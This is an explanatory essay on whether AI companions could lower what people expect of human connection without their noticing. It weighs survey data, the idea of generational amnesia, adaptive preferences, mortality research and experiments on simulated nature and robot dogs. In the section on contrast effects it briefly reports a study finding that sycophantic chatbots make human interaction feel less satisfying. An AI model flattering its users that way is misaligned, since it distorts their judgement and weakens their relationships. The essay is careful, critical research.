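# Could AI Companionship Lower What People Expect of Human Connection Without Anyone Noticing?

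## The worry and where it came from

An AI companion is an AI system that a person talks to for company, support or romance, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. One worry is that people could have less human contact and also come to see less contact as normal. This would be unusually hard to check, because people surveyed about their friendships would still say they were content. The worry draws on psychological research about the natural world, particularly the ideas that a simulation of nature gives people less than nature does and that each generation takes the world of its own childhood as normal.

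### AI companions and the people who use them

Some companies sell companionship outright. On Character.AI, according to Michael Robb of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, users talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures or create their own. Replika and Nomi are similar products. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude were released mainly for answering questions, writing and programming, but people also talk to them about break-ups and bad nights. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats companionship as a bond that a person can form with many kinds of AI, as does the definition above. Under this definition, a list of installed apps doesn't show who has an AI companion, so researchers have to ask people, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

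For adults, the best recent figures are in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in the United States in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Only 4% said they used them for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information, according to a chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Young adults were more likely to report getting emotional support from chatbots, according to another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

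Figures for American teenagers run from about one in eight to nearly three in four. The low figure is also from Pew, and Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The high figure comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media ran in April and May 2025. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted ChatGPT and Claude where teenagers used them that way. On that definition, 72% had tried one, but CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* reports that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% daily. Nightingale's *One third of American teens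 use AI chatbots for 'social interaction'* notes that only a third of the teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships, and 46% regarded them as a tool or program. The 72% therefore reflects curiosity at least as much as attachment. It is also dated, because Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenage suicides.

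Newer surveys of young people have not settled the matter. Common Sense Media's first yearly census (2026), of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day, but those figures cover AI of every kind. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers use chatbots for these purposes, but the figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many seek emotional support.

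The largest of the recent studies is an international online survey by Gallup of more than 16,000 young people. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% said they had an AI companion and about 93% said they had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both figures describe the same sample, at least 26% of respondents had both, or nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. That counts against the idea that companion users have no one else, but it doesn't show whether they see their friends less than they otherwise would.

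### From fish stocks to robot dogs

The idea of a slipping baseline comes from fisheries science. In a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state of the sea, and measures decline only from there. Suppose a stock falls from 100 to 70 during one career, from 70 to 49 during the next and from 49 to 34 during a third. Each generation reports a loss of about 30%, although the stock has fallen by about two thirds overall. Pauly's remedy was to take old records and anecdotes seriously as data.

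Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington, reached a similar idea by talking to children. For a 1995 study, Kahn and a coauthor interviewed 72 Black children in the inner city of Houston, then among the more polluted American cities. Kahn (2015) recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that two thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and that many spoke of it as a moral matter. But knowing about pollution in general did not mean recognizing it at home. A child who has only ever known one polluted city has nothing cleaner to compare it with. Kahn came to call this environmental generational amnesia. As Kahn (2026) now defines it in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, each generation bases its idea of a normal natural world on the environment of its childhood, so as the environment degrades, each generation takes a poorer one as normal.

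Kahn distinguishes the two ideas, though they are close enough that people often treat them as one. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, Kahn says Pauly assumes that good records can correct people's sense of what is normal. Kahn is less hopeful, because information can't easily change a sense of normal that forms in early childhood. If Pauly is right, an archive of how people used to live is a large part of the cure, but if Kahn is right, people could read the archive, believe it and still not feel that anything was missing. Kahn elsewhere describes the evidence for the idea as "still modest", though consistent.

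*The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* (Kahn, Severson and Ruckert, 2009) brought simulation into the argument. It defined technological nature as technologies that "mediate, augment, or simulate the natural world", such as wildlife webcams, robot pets and a screen that shows the view outside in place of a window. The three researchers interpreted their experiments as showing that such things do people more good than no nature but less than the real thing. The argument depends on this middling result, because people would soon abandon a simulation that did nothing for them, while one that does part of the job can replace the original. Children who grow up with the substitute have no reason to think of it as one. "The good enough will become the good", as Kahn put it in a University of Washington news release. The researchers feared that people would in this way lower the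 baseline for "a full measure of the human experience and of human flourishing". They presented this as a concern and an area for future research, and had not measured it.

### From robot dogs to chatbots

Kahn's own group first extended the worry from nature to machines that stand in for people, at least for robots and children. *Technological nature*, a 2009 book chapter from the same laboratory, discusses a screen, a robot dog and Robovie, a humanoid robot it calls "a technological human", and ends with the same warning about a shifting baseline. Kahn later said of robot nannies, in a University of Washington news item, that "we might be dumbing down relationships".

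Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, has pressed the point hardest. She has studied people's attachments to computers, robotic toys and phones for decades. In the abstract of *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she wrote that people increasingly behave as though they "no longer privilege authentic emotion". She put the argument in the subtitle of *Alone Together* (2011), *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*. In a 2018 essay, *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, she concluded that robots may be better than nothing but still won't be enough. Kahn's ranking for nature is the same, with forests in place of people. Turkle's essay opens with a 16-year-old girl who liked the idea of a computer companion mainly because she had found people so disappointing.

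Turkle claims that people settle for pretend empathy from chatbots. Many find it fairly satisfying even though they know it is pretend, she said in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024). She came close to stating the baseline worry for AI in a keynote covered in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends*, where she described a public "so much further along this path of being satisfied with less". Her newest book, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), extends this worry. When people use chatbots as friends, lovers and therapists, "we accept as sufficient what machines can offer", according to MIT's page for the book. The book also considers generations who grow up with an ideal listener in their pocket. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes Turkle's prediction that they "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity".

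This position includes two different predictions. One is that people will become content with less from each other, and the other is that they will become harder to please. Turkle described the second in an interview with Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*: "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". A friend who is sometimes busy, tired or blunt compares badly with a chatbot that never is. This contrast effect, in which people seem harder work or less satisfying beside an AI, should lead to complaints, whereas people who have become content with less should say nothing. Both could happen at once, if people need less company and also tolerate less friction in the company they keep, but a study that found one would not have shown the other.

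Turkle's evidence is mostly interviews and observation. Cooperman retells one case from the book, about an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and regards them as the same kind of thing. The case illustrates what the process might look like from inside, but not how common it is or whether the boy's expectations of people have fallen. Some of the numbers around the book also need care. MIT's page describes "over 70% of teens" as relying on AI for companionship and emotional support. The source appears to be Common Sense Media's figure of 72%, which was the share of teens who had ever tried an AI companion.

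The link between the nature research and today's AI companions is partly argued in the literature and partly an analogy. Kahn and colleagues extended their argument from simulated nature to humanoid robots. Turkle argues that expectations of human relationships are falling, but she draws on her own fieldwork, not on experiments with nature views and robot dogs. The further claim, that findings about nature give reason to expect the same of chatbots and friendship, is an analogy that could fail in several places. A chatbot answers back, unlike a view of trees on a screen. Forests disappear whether or not anyone watches them on a screen, whereas other people are still there to be called. And chatbots that can hold a long personal conversation are only a few years old, so nobody has yet grown up with them and reached adulthood. The analogy suggests what to look for, but it isn't evidence that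 expectations are falling.

### Level and standard

Answering this question requires distinguishing the level of connection from the standard of connection. The level is how much human contact and support people have, measured the same way at every date. The standard is how much contact, and what kind, people regard as normal or sufficient.

Suppose a woman has dinner with friends eight evenings a month and thinks that is about right. Ten years later she goes out twice a month and thinks that is about right too. In either year, she would say she sees enough of her friends. Her level of contact has fallen by three quarters, and her standard has fallen with it. This is a baseline shift, a lasting change in the standard that follows a change in the level. Her answers don't reveal it because a question about satisfaction measures only the gap between the two. If her standard had stayed at eight,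 she would now say she was lonely. She would also complain if her level had stayed at eight while her standard rose to twelve, although she would have lost nothing. When the same shift happens across generations, because the young start from the lower standard and never knew another, it is generational amnesia applied to human contact.

The woman in the example may not have been harmed. She may have small children or a happy marriage, or she may simply like quiet evenings. Kahn (2011), in *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life*, insists that adaptation is in itself neither good nor bad, and distinguishes two kinds of harm. Direct harms are those a person experiences, such as a smashed toe or a breakdown. Harms of unfulfilled flourishing are missed benefits that a person could and perhaps should have had, whether or not the person knows about them. Kahn's examples include a child who never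 hears music and grows up indifferent to it, and an adult whose difficult childhood leaves them unable to form a deep loving relationship.

Kahn himself raises the obvious objection that a dog does not suffer from not being a wolf. He replies that the dog has become a different animal with different needs, a change he estimates took hundreds of generations. Until humans change that much, he argues, the benchmark is what they are capable of, whatever they have come to expect. This seems right for air pollution, which damages people's lungs regardless of what they think is normal. It is more open to dispute for friendship, because someone who thinks a good life is one that satisfies the person living it will deny that contented people with few friends have lost anything. Researchers can measure a baseline shift without settling this dispute, but it does bear on whether the shift is bad.

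### Effect sizes, intervals and random assignment

Studies of loneliness and friendship use many different questionnaires, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a loneliness scale is 10 points and chatbot users average 2 points higher than non-users, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by a common rule of thumb. The average user would be lonelier than about 58% of non-users, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

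Any such figure comes from a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. An interval from 0.05 to 0.35 suggests a real effect of uncertain size, while one from −0.1 to 0.5 is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. For Pew's finding that 10% of adults seek emotional support from chatbots, a simple calculation from the sample size gives an interval of roughly 9% to 11%. Intervals account only for chance differences between samples, not for the wording of a question, which probably explains most of the gap between Pew's 12% of teenagers and Common Sense Media's 72%.

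Random assignment deals with a different problem, which is that people may turn to chatbots because they are lonely. Users would then be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect. If researchers let chance decide who uses a chatbot, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference larger than luck would explain is evidence that the chatbot caused it. Pew's respondents chose whether to confide in a chatbot, so researchers can use that kind of survey to count those who did, but not to determine how confiding affected them.

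## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

No single study could test the worry as a whole, because it consists of four claims, each of which could be false:

1. An AI companion gives people less than human company does.
2. AI companions displace human company, meaning that time or requests for help go to an AI and would otherwise have gone to a person.
3. People's standard of connection falls along with their level of connection, so they don't feel the loss.
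4. The next cohort (people born in the same period) takes on the lower standard, and the change becomes hard to reverse.

The worry is correct only if all four claims are true. Someone who thought the first claim 70% likely, and each later claim 70% likely given the ones before it, would have to put the probability of all four at about 24% (0.7⁴). Proving any one claim would raise that only to about 34%. These numbers are illustrative, but studies of a single claim are often reported as if they settled the whole question.

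If AI company were as good as human company, a person who replaced human company with it would lose nothing, but their friends might. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study that followed users over time, points out that human relationships are reciprocal, so someone who turns to an AI also leaves less company for the people around them. Surveying only the users about how they were doing would miss this.

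AI companionship may not displace human contact. An hour with a chatbot can replace an hour of television or of lying awake, which leaves human contact unchanged. If human contact did fall while people still expected as much from it, they would feel lonelier and say so. That could be a serious problem, but an ordinary survey would detect it, and the people affected would have a reason to do something about it.

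The claim about the next cohort seems the most speculative of the four. Children learn what friendship is from grandparents, novels and other families as well as from their own parents, so they may not inherit a lower standard. Even if they did, they could in principle raise it again. The worry is that by then they would have reached lock-in, the point after which a change is hard or slow to reverse even if people want to, perhaps because clubs have closed or social skills have faded. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes the risk that a taste for frictionless, one-sided interaction will spread and weaken norms of reciprocity, which is one way this might happen.

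### A small model of generational loss

The arithmetic that applied to Pauly's fish stocks also applies to human contact. Suppose that contact falls by 10% per generation, and that each generation takes the level of its childhood as normal. After n generations, contact is at 0.9ⁿ of its original level. After five, it has fallen by 41%, although no generation saw it fall by more than 10%.

Complete amnesia is an extreme assumption. A milder one is that each generation sets its standard halfway between the level it knew in childhood and its parents' standard. The last column below shows the loss people would then perceive.

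| Generation | Level in childhood | Level in adulthood | Total loss since the start | Perceived loss, complete amnesia | Perceived loss, half amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 81 | 73 | 27% | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 73 | 66 | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 66 | 59 | 41% | 10% | 19% |

With half amnesia the perceived loss never passes 20%, however long the decline goes on. In general, let d be the share of contact lost per generation and a the weight people give to their own childhood, with the rest on their parents' standard. If a is larger than d, the ratio r of standard to level settles where r(1 − d) = a + (1 − a)r, which gives r = a/(a − d). The perceived loss is then 1 − 1/r, or d/a. So the worry requires a to be large compared with d, but it doesn't require people to forget everything. Researchers could try to estimate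 a by asking people of different ages what they regard as normal.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats contact as one quantity, although people could have fewer acquaintances and closer friends. It assumes a constant rate of decline with no floor, and the result depends heavily on that rate. Over five generations, contact falls by 23% if the rate is 5% per generation and by 67% if it is 20%. The model also assumes that people who lose a tenth of their contact do nothing in response. It does not include AI, so longer working hours or television could produce the same decline. Five generations of 25 years span 125 years, and today's chatbots have existed for less than one generation.

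The model also doesn't fully explain why nobody would notice the decline. Each generation in the table loses 10% during its own lifetime, so for nobody to complain, adults must lower their own standards over time, as the woman with the monthly dinners did in the earlier example. This is a different process from children starting with a lower standard, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

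### Five accounts and what they predict

To detect an unnoticed decline in what people expect of human connection, a study must be able to distinguish it from the alternatives. The table lists what each account predicts if AI companions become common.

| Account | Level of connection | Standard of connection | Satisfaction | Outcomes that don't depend on standards, such as health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
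| Unnoticed erosion | Falls | Falls with the level | Steady | Worse |
| Noticed erosion | Falls | Steady | Falls | Worse |
| Contrast effect | Steady at first | Rises | Falls | Little change at first |
| Harmless adaptation | Falls | Falls with the level | Steady | No worse |
| AI adds to human contact | Steady or rises | Steady | Steady or rises | No worse, perhaps better |

Unnoticed erosion and harmless adaptation have the same entries for level, standard and satisfaction, so no survey of those three things could distinguish them, however large or well designed. They differ only on whether having less contact harms people in ways they don't perceive, which is why the table has a final column.

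Steady satisfaction on its own shows even less, since it fits the worry and two of the four reasons to dismiss it. A headline that AI companion users are as happy with their friendships as everyone else would be good news if their level of contact had also held up.

A contrast effect leads people to expect more of each other, whereas generational amnesia leads them to accept less. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found the pattern of a contrast effect over three weeks, with lower satisfaction and no detectable change in time spent with people. Interviewees in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) and *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) also described expecting more of human partners. These findings are reasons for concern, but not evidence of generational amnesia.

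The two effects could also cancel out if a questionnaire combined them into one score for expectations. Someone might come to think that seeing friends twice a month is plenty and also that a good friend answers every message within the hour. Their score could stay the same even though one expectation had fallen and the other had risen. Researchers therefore have to ask separately how much contact people want and how much effort or friction they will put up with.

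One effect could also lead to the other over time. *Living with AI Companions* suggests that human relationships may come to seem effortful or unrewarding compared with AI, so that users substitute AI for people more often and the displacement reinforces itself. People would then become dissatisfied first and have less human contact later, and their standard might fall only once they had got used to having less. An early survey would find a contrast effect, while one taken twenty years later might find contentment.

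People can also contact their friends less without any change in standards, so reduced contact is not evidence that standards have changed. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed, distinguishes between what a person expects from a relationship and what they could get elsewhere. Someone may expect as much of a friend as before, and be as pleased as ever when they meet, but ring less often because a chatbot is available at midnight.

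The hopeful account also has some support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week trial in which people who used an AI companion became less lonely than people who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. The paper calls this evidence tentative. It adds that the two strongest studies with contrary findings, a four-week randomized trial and a twelve-month panel, had no comparison group without AI, so it is hard to say whether human contact would have fallen anyway.

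### Whether people can lose something they don't miss

Suppose a study did find that contact and standards fell while satisfaction held steady. A common reaction is that people will adapt and be fine. Kahn separates this reaction into three claims: that we will adapt, that adapting is how we evolved, and that adapting is good for us. He accepts the first two but denies that the third is always true. For example, he says that if everyone went to prison for life, most would survive and adjust, but they might also get fatter, become more violent, or shut down emotionally and hardly be aware of it.

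The example shows that people can adapt to their conditions without doing well. But it is persuasive largely because an outsider can see the prisoners' weight and violence, whatever the prisoners think of their lives. Whether people with AI companions show comparable signs of harm is the question in dispute. Prisoners are also held against their will, whereas most people choose to open a chatbot.

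Kahn also distinguishes harms by how long they last. Jet lag passes within days. A large cat brought from the wild to a zoo may pace its cage for the rest of its life, but its offspring often adjust much more easily. Kahn thinks the same can be true of country people who move to a crowded city and of their children. Other harms may last for hundreds of generations, and people stop recognizing them because everybody has them.

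An optimist about AI companions will think that losing human contact resembles moving to the city, which is hard on people who remember another way of life but not on their children. Kahn, who judges by what people are capable of, would presumably place the loss among the long-lasting harms. Which view is right depends on how much human contact people need and how far that need can adapt, an empirical question that Kahn's categories don't settle.

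Kahn uses an example to show that a person can be harmed without knowing it. A distant relative leaves someone ten million dollars, but a corrupt lawyer forges a new will and diverts the money. The heir never hears of it but has surely lost something. The example is convincing because the heir had a right to the money and would have wanted it. It is less clear that a contented person with two friends has a right to six, or would want them.

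Another of Kahn's examples is closer to AI companionship. People in a town build a quick trail to a river pool that used to take hours of scrambling to reach. Kahn thinks the trail deprives them of the journey out and back, which was part of what made the pool worth reaching, and that later visitors won't know anything is missing. The trail's defenders reply that it is elitist to keep the pool for people with time and stamina. Much of the disagreement about AI companions is similar, with one side valuing the effort that friendship takes and the other thinking of people who could never have managed that effort.

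Philosophers call wants that shrink to fit the circumstances adaptive preferences. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes the standard case as scaling back desires to what is probable or at least possible. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable of the fox that stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, and attributes the change to a "blind causal mechanism" rather than to reasoning. He argues that such adaptation is a problem for judging policies by how well they satisfy people. If preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction would be no guide to which policy is better. By that standard, any amount of human contact, including none, would count as acceptable for people with AI companions.

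The economist Amartya Sen objected to satisfaction as a measure of well-being on similar grounds. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that a hungry, ill and homeless person can still rank high in happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen was writing about severe deprivation, where his argument is persuasive because nobody doubts that hunger is bad. People disagree about how much friendship is enough, so applying the argument to friendship requires an extra premise about what people need.

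The fox wanted the grapes before it gave them up. Sour grapes is therefore a good model for an adult who has lost friends and decides that they were overrated, but a child who grows up with AI companions and never has close friends may never have wanted them. Asking people whether they used to want more would identify only the adult.

The philosopher Serene Khader has proposed a test that covers both. By her definition, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and wouldn't have formed under good ones. Khader also warns that observers can misapply such a test. They may mistake a constraint for a fact about the person's psychology, as when a nurse on night shifts says she doesn't need a social life. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a new father sees his friends less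 because he would rather be at home. Or they may fail to recognize a good life because it differs from their own, which seems especially likely when a middle-aged researcher studies teenagers who socialize online. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real, but she cites a review by David Clark that found only limited support for them in development studies.

Some philosophers go further and defend adapting. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that people's own appraisals show which ones are. Someone who once longed to be popular and now prefers quiet evenings may look back on the change with relief. On the simplest version of this view, people who are satisfied have lost nothing. This at least stops researchers from telling contented people that they are mistaken about their own lives. Its weakness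 is that people need something to compare in order to judge well, and someone who has never had a close friendship is partly guessing about its worth in a way that an adult who remembers one is not.

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) draws on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo's idea that loneliness is a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. It is unpleasant so that people will do something about it, such as texting a friend, managing a quarrel better or noticing that they have been boring others. Boredom similarly drove people to invent and explore, until phones made it rare. If an AI companion takes away the discomfort of loneliness, it may also take away the reason to seek people out, even if standards for human connection don't fall.

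Bloom's argument adds a possibility that the table doesn't include. People have less human contact and their standard stays the same, but they count the AI toward meeting it, so they are satisfied. From the outside, this would look like unnoticed erosion, although nobody's idea of enough company had changed. A deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a set time, could help distinguish the two. Without the AI, people would soon feel lonely if their standard had held, but should mind much less if it had fallen.

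Bloom is not against AI companions. He earlier co-wrote the paper "In Praise of Empathic A.I.", and he makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal, especially the elderly and the cognitively impaired. He thinks their loneliness is needless suffering and that offering them comfort is "simply humane". The exception may cover more people than it seems to, because by his own account roughly half of Americans over sixty say they are lonely, depending on how the question is phrased. This suggests that the signal often fails to bring about the remedy. There is also too little money and human attention to give every lonely person a listener.

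For someone with no company, the alternative to a chatbot is usually an evening alone. The chatbot has little human contact to displace, so displacement can't do much harm, and even a poor substitute may be a clear gain. An average over all users could therefore hide both a benefit to isolated people and a loss to people who had friends and stopped calling them. The claim is more plausible and easier to test if it is limited to people who had human company available.

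### A measure that doesn't adapt

Death rates don't depend on what people consider normal. If people with less human contact die sooner even when they are content, their contentment doesn't show that they have lost nothing.

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), which pooled 148 studies that had followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 59%. Odds are not the same as chances. About 29% of the participants died, so if half had strong relationships and half had weak ones, roughly 25% of the well-connected would have died, compared with 33% of the others.

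The strength of the association between social relationships and survival depended on what the studies measured. Measures that combined several aspects of social life, such as marriage, network size and participation, were associated with 91% higher odds of survival. Living with someone rather than alone was associated with only 19% higher odds, and the confidence interval just included no effect. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also concluded that the association wasn't limited to people with no relationships. This matters here because AI companions are more likely to reduce people's social contact than to end it.

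Newer reviews also find a higher risk of death, and they separate isolation (a low level of contact) from loneliness (the feeling of having too little). According to *Loneliness without an epidemic*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of 90 studies and 2.2 million people found that the risk was 32% higher with isolation and 14% higher with loneliness. In *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025) also found a 14% higher risk with loneliness in older adults, though a statistical test suggested that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

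The most important question for unnoticed erosion is whether isolation predicts death in people who don't feel lonely. In *The unique and synergistic effects of social isolation and loneliness*, Aartsen, Vangen and colleagues (2024) followed 9,952 middle-aged and older Norwegians for up to 20 years. They scored isolation by giving people one point each for having no partner and for seeing or hearing from children, siblings or friends less than once a month. After adjustment for loneliness, health, income and education, each extra point was associated with a 16% higher death rate for women and 15% for men. Loneliness no longer predicted death after the same adjustments when the researchers measured it with questions that avoided the word, although men who said outright that they were lonely did have a higher death rate. The risk from isolation therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether people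 mind it.

In the Norwegian study, the risk of death came mainly from having no partner and little contact with children. Rare contact with friends did not clearly predict death once the researchers had adjusted for the other factors, so the study gives the worry less support here. If AI companions mostly displace conversations with friends, the effect may not show up in death rates.

It is also uncertain how much isolation causes early death, since illness can isolate people and poverty can lead to both. In *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, adults diagnosed with loneliness had a 52% higher death rate than matched controls over one year but only 29% over five, as one would expect if some of them were already seriously ill when diagnosed. Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, looked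 for causal effects using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared siblings, which removes the influence of a shared upbringing and some of the influence of genes, and found that the more isolated sibling did tend to die sooner. They also used genetic variants associated with isolation, which people inherit largely at random, but this method was too imprecise to show whether isolation affects death rates. They found no consistent evidence that isolation causes heart disease, stroke or diabetes, though they could not rule it out.

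In the same study, the correlation between isolation and loneliness was only 0.13, so isolation explained less than 2% of the variation in whether people often felt lonely. Both measures were crude, but a loneliness survey is clearly a poor guide to how much contact people have. Isolation also appeared to lower happiness, but in the genetic analysis this effect vanished once the researchers took loneliness into account. Isolation may therefore make people unhappy largely by making them lonely. If so, happiness, unlike mortality, could adapt as people's standards fell, because they might no longer feel lonely when isolated.

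Mortality is a limited measure of what AI companions do. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues excluded studies of support from nonhuman sources such as pets, so we can't infer from their result whether talking to a chatbot offers any of the same protection. Longer life is only part of what people want from friendship, and a society could become lonelier in Kahn's sense without anyone dying sooner. Any effect on mortality could also take decades to appear. The participants in the 2010 meta-analysis were 64 on average when the studies began, an age that today's teenage chatbot users will reach in the 2070s.

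## Checking whether simulated nature gives people less

The evidence that a simulation gives people less than the real thing comes mostly from experiments on nature. Most of them test only half of Kahn's ranking, either that simulated nature is better than none or that it is worse than real nature. The best-known experiment supports only the second claim.

### The plasma window

*A Plasma Display Window?* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) reports that experiment. Ninety college students worked, one at a time, at a desk in a university office. Thirty faced a window overlooking a fountain and trees, 30 faced a plasma screen showing the same scene live in high definition, and 30 faced a blank wall.

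Each student wore a heart monitor, waited five minutes, did four tasks, including thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and then waited another five minutes. Before each of the six periods, a researcher came in to explain what came next, a mild stress that raised the student's heart rate. The researchers measured how fast it fell over the following 60 seconds, while a camera recorded where the student looked.

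Heart rates fell faster in front of the real window than in front of the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. Students with the screen looked at it as often as students with the window looked outside, but for less time. The more time students spent looking at the window, the faster their heart rates fell, which was not true of the screen. In Medical Xpress' *Scenes of nature trump technology in reducing low-level stress* (2008), Kahn said he was surprised because he had expected the screen to come between the window and the wall.

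On this measure, the simulation was no better than nothing, yet the students kept looking at the screen. However, they had little else to look at, and the session lasted only about 40 minutes.

The experiment had a serious weakness because the researchers couldn't assign students to the three conditions at random. According to a summary by The Center for Health Design (2015), installing and removing the screen took so much effort that they ran the whole screen group in the first five weeks and the whole window group in the next five, with half of the wall group in each period. Anything that changed between July and September, such as the kind of student who volunteered, could explain part of the difference between window and screen. Splitting the wall group offers some protection, since its two halves should have recovered equally fast if the period made no difference.

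Only the real window let in daylight, which may calm people whatever the view. Jarrett (2008), in *Nature on plasma TV not as beneficial as through a window*, points out that students at the window recovered no faster on bright days than on dull ones. This counts against the daylight explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some daylight comes in even on dull days. The screen also lacked depth, so the view didn't shift when students moved their heads. The researchers thought it more likely that students got less from the screen because they knew it wasn't real, but did not test this.

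The groups were also small. A simple comparison of two groups of 30 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Taking six measurements per student would have helped, but the experiment may still have missed a modest benefit from the screen.

### Living with a screen for a window

A field study from the same laboratory, *Office Window of the Future?*, gives a much better impression of the technology. The researchers put large plasma screens in seven inside offices at a university and showed a live view of the outdoors for 16 weeks. In interviews, journals and emails, the occupants said they felt more connected to nature and the community around them, and that their well-being and thinking had improved. They worried mainly about the privacy of passers-by the camera filmed.

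This is weak evidence of a benefit. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just received a large screen for their office may be inclined to praise it. But 16 weeks with a view could benefit people in ways that 60 seconds of heart rate data wouldn't show.

In Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009), Kahn says the answer depends on the comparison: "If we compare it to no nature, technological nature works pretty well". But these two studies used a different measure for each comparison. The evidence that the screen is better than nothing comes from what people said about it, while the evidence that it is worse than a window comes from their heart rate.

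### Robot dogs and live dogs

A robot dog is much closer to a companion than a window is. Sony's AIBO, which sold for about $1,500, could chase and kick a ball, offer its paw, learn new behavior and signal moods with lights. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, compared how 72 children aged 7 to 15 behaved with an AIBO and with a live Australian Shepherd. Each child played with each dog for 45 minutes, according to Jarrett (2009), in *What do children make of robot dogs?*

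The children spent more time touching the live dog and staying within arm's reach of it. They were more likely to prod the robot and pick it up like an object. More of them believed that the live dog had a biological nature, mental states, a capacity for social relationships and moral standing than believed this of the robot. The gap was fairly small for moral standing, at 86% for the dog and 76% for the robot.

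In other ways the children treated the robot and the dog alike. More than 80% spoke to the robot and gave it commands as often as they did with the dog, and they were no more willing to say it was all right to hit the robot than the dog. Over 60% said the robot had mental states and could be social. Older children tended to see it as less real.

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues later acknowledged in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012) that the figures for moral standing are hard to interpret. Two of the five questions were whether it would be all right to destroy AIBO or throw it in the garbage. A child could object to either because it is wasteful, as someone might object to throwing out an expensive computer.

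Adult owners seem to have separated affection from obligation more sharply. In an earlier analysis of over 3,000 posts on AIBO forums, reviewed in the same paper, 59% treated the robot as a social being but only 12% gave it moral standing. One owner wrote that it "always makes me feel better when things aren't so great". Forum posters are presumably fonder of their robot dogs than most owners, but the posts suggest that people can take comfort from a companion they think they owe very little.

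Kahn regards this lack of obligation as the main thing missing from a robot pet. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, he says a live animal's needs teach children "that their own desires don't always come first". This is plausible, but the AIBO studies didn't test it. Melson and colleagues recorded what children did and believed, not whether they were happier, calmer or more considerate afterwards. Less touching could mean that the robot gave less comfort, or only that metal is less pleasant to stroke than fur.

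The choice of comparison also matters here, because the robot dog AIBO seems lifelike next to a stuffed toy but more like an object next to a live dog. University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002) describes research in which preschoolers often tossed, squished or sat on a stuffed dog, but tended to stroke AIBO gently, much as they would a real dog.

### Real settings and their simulations

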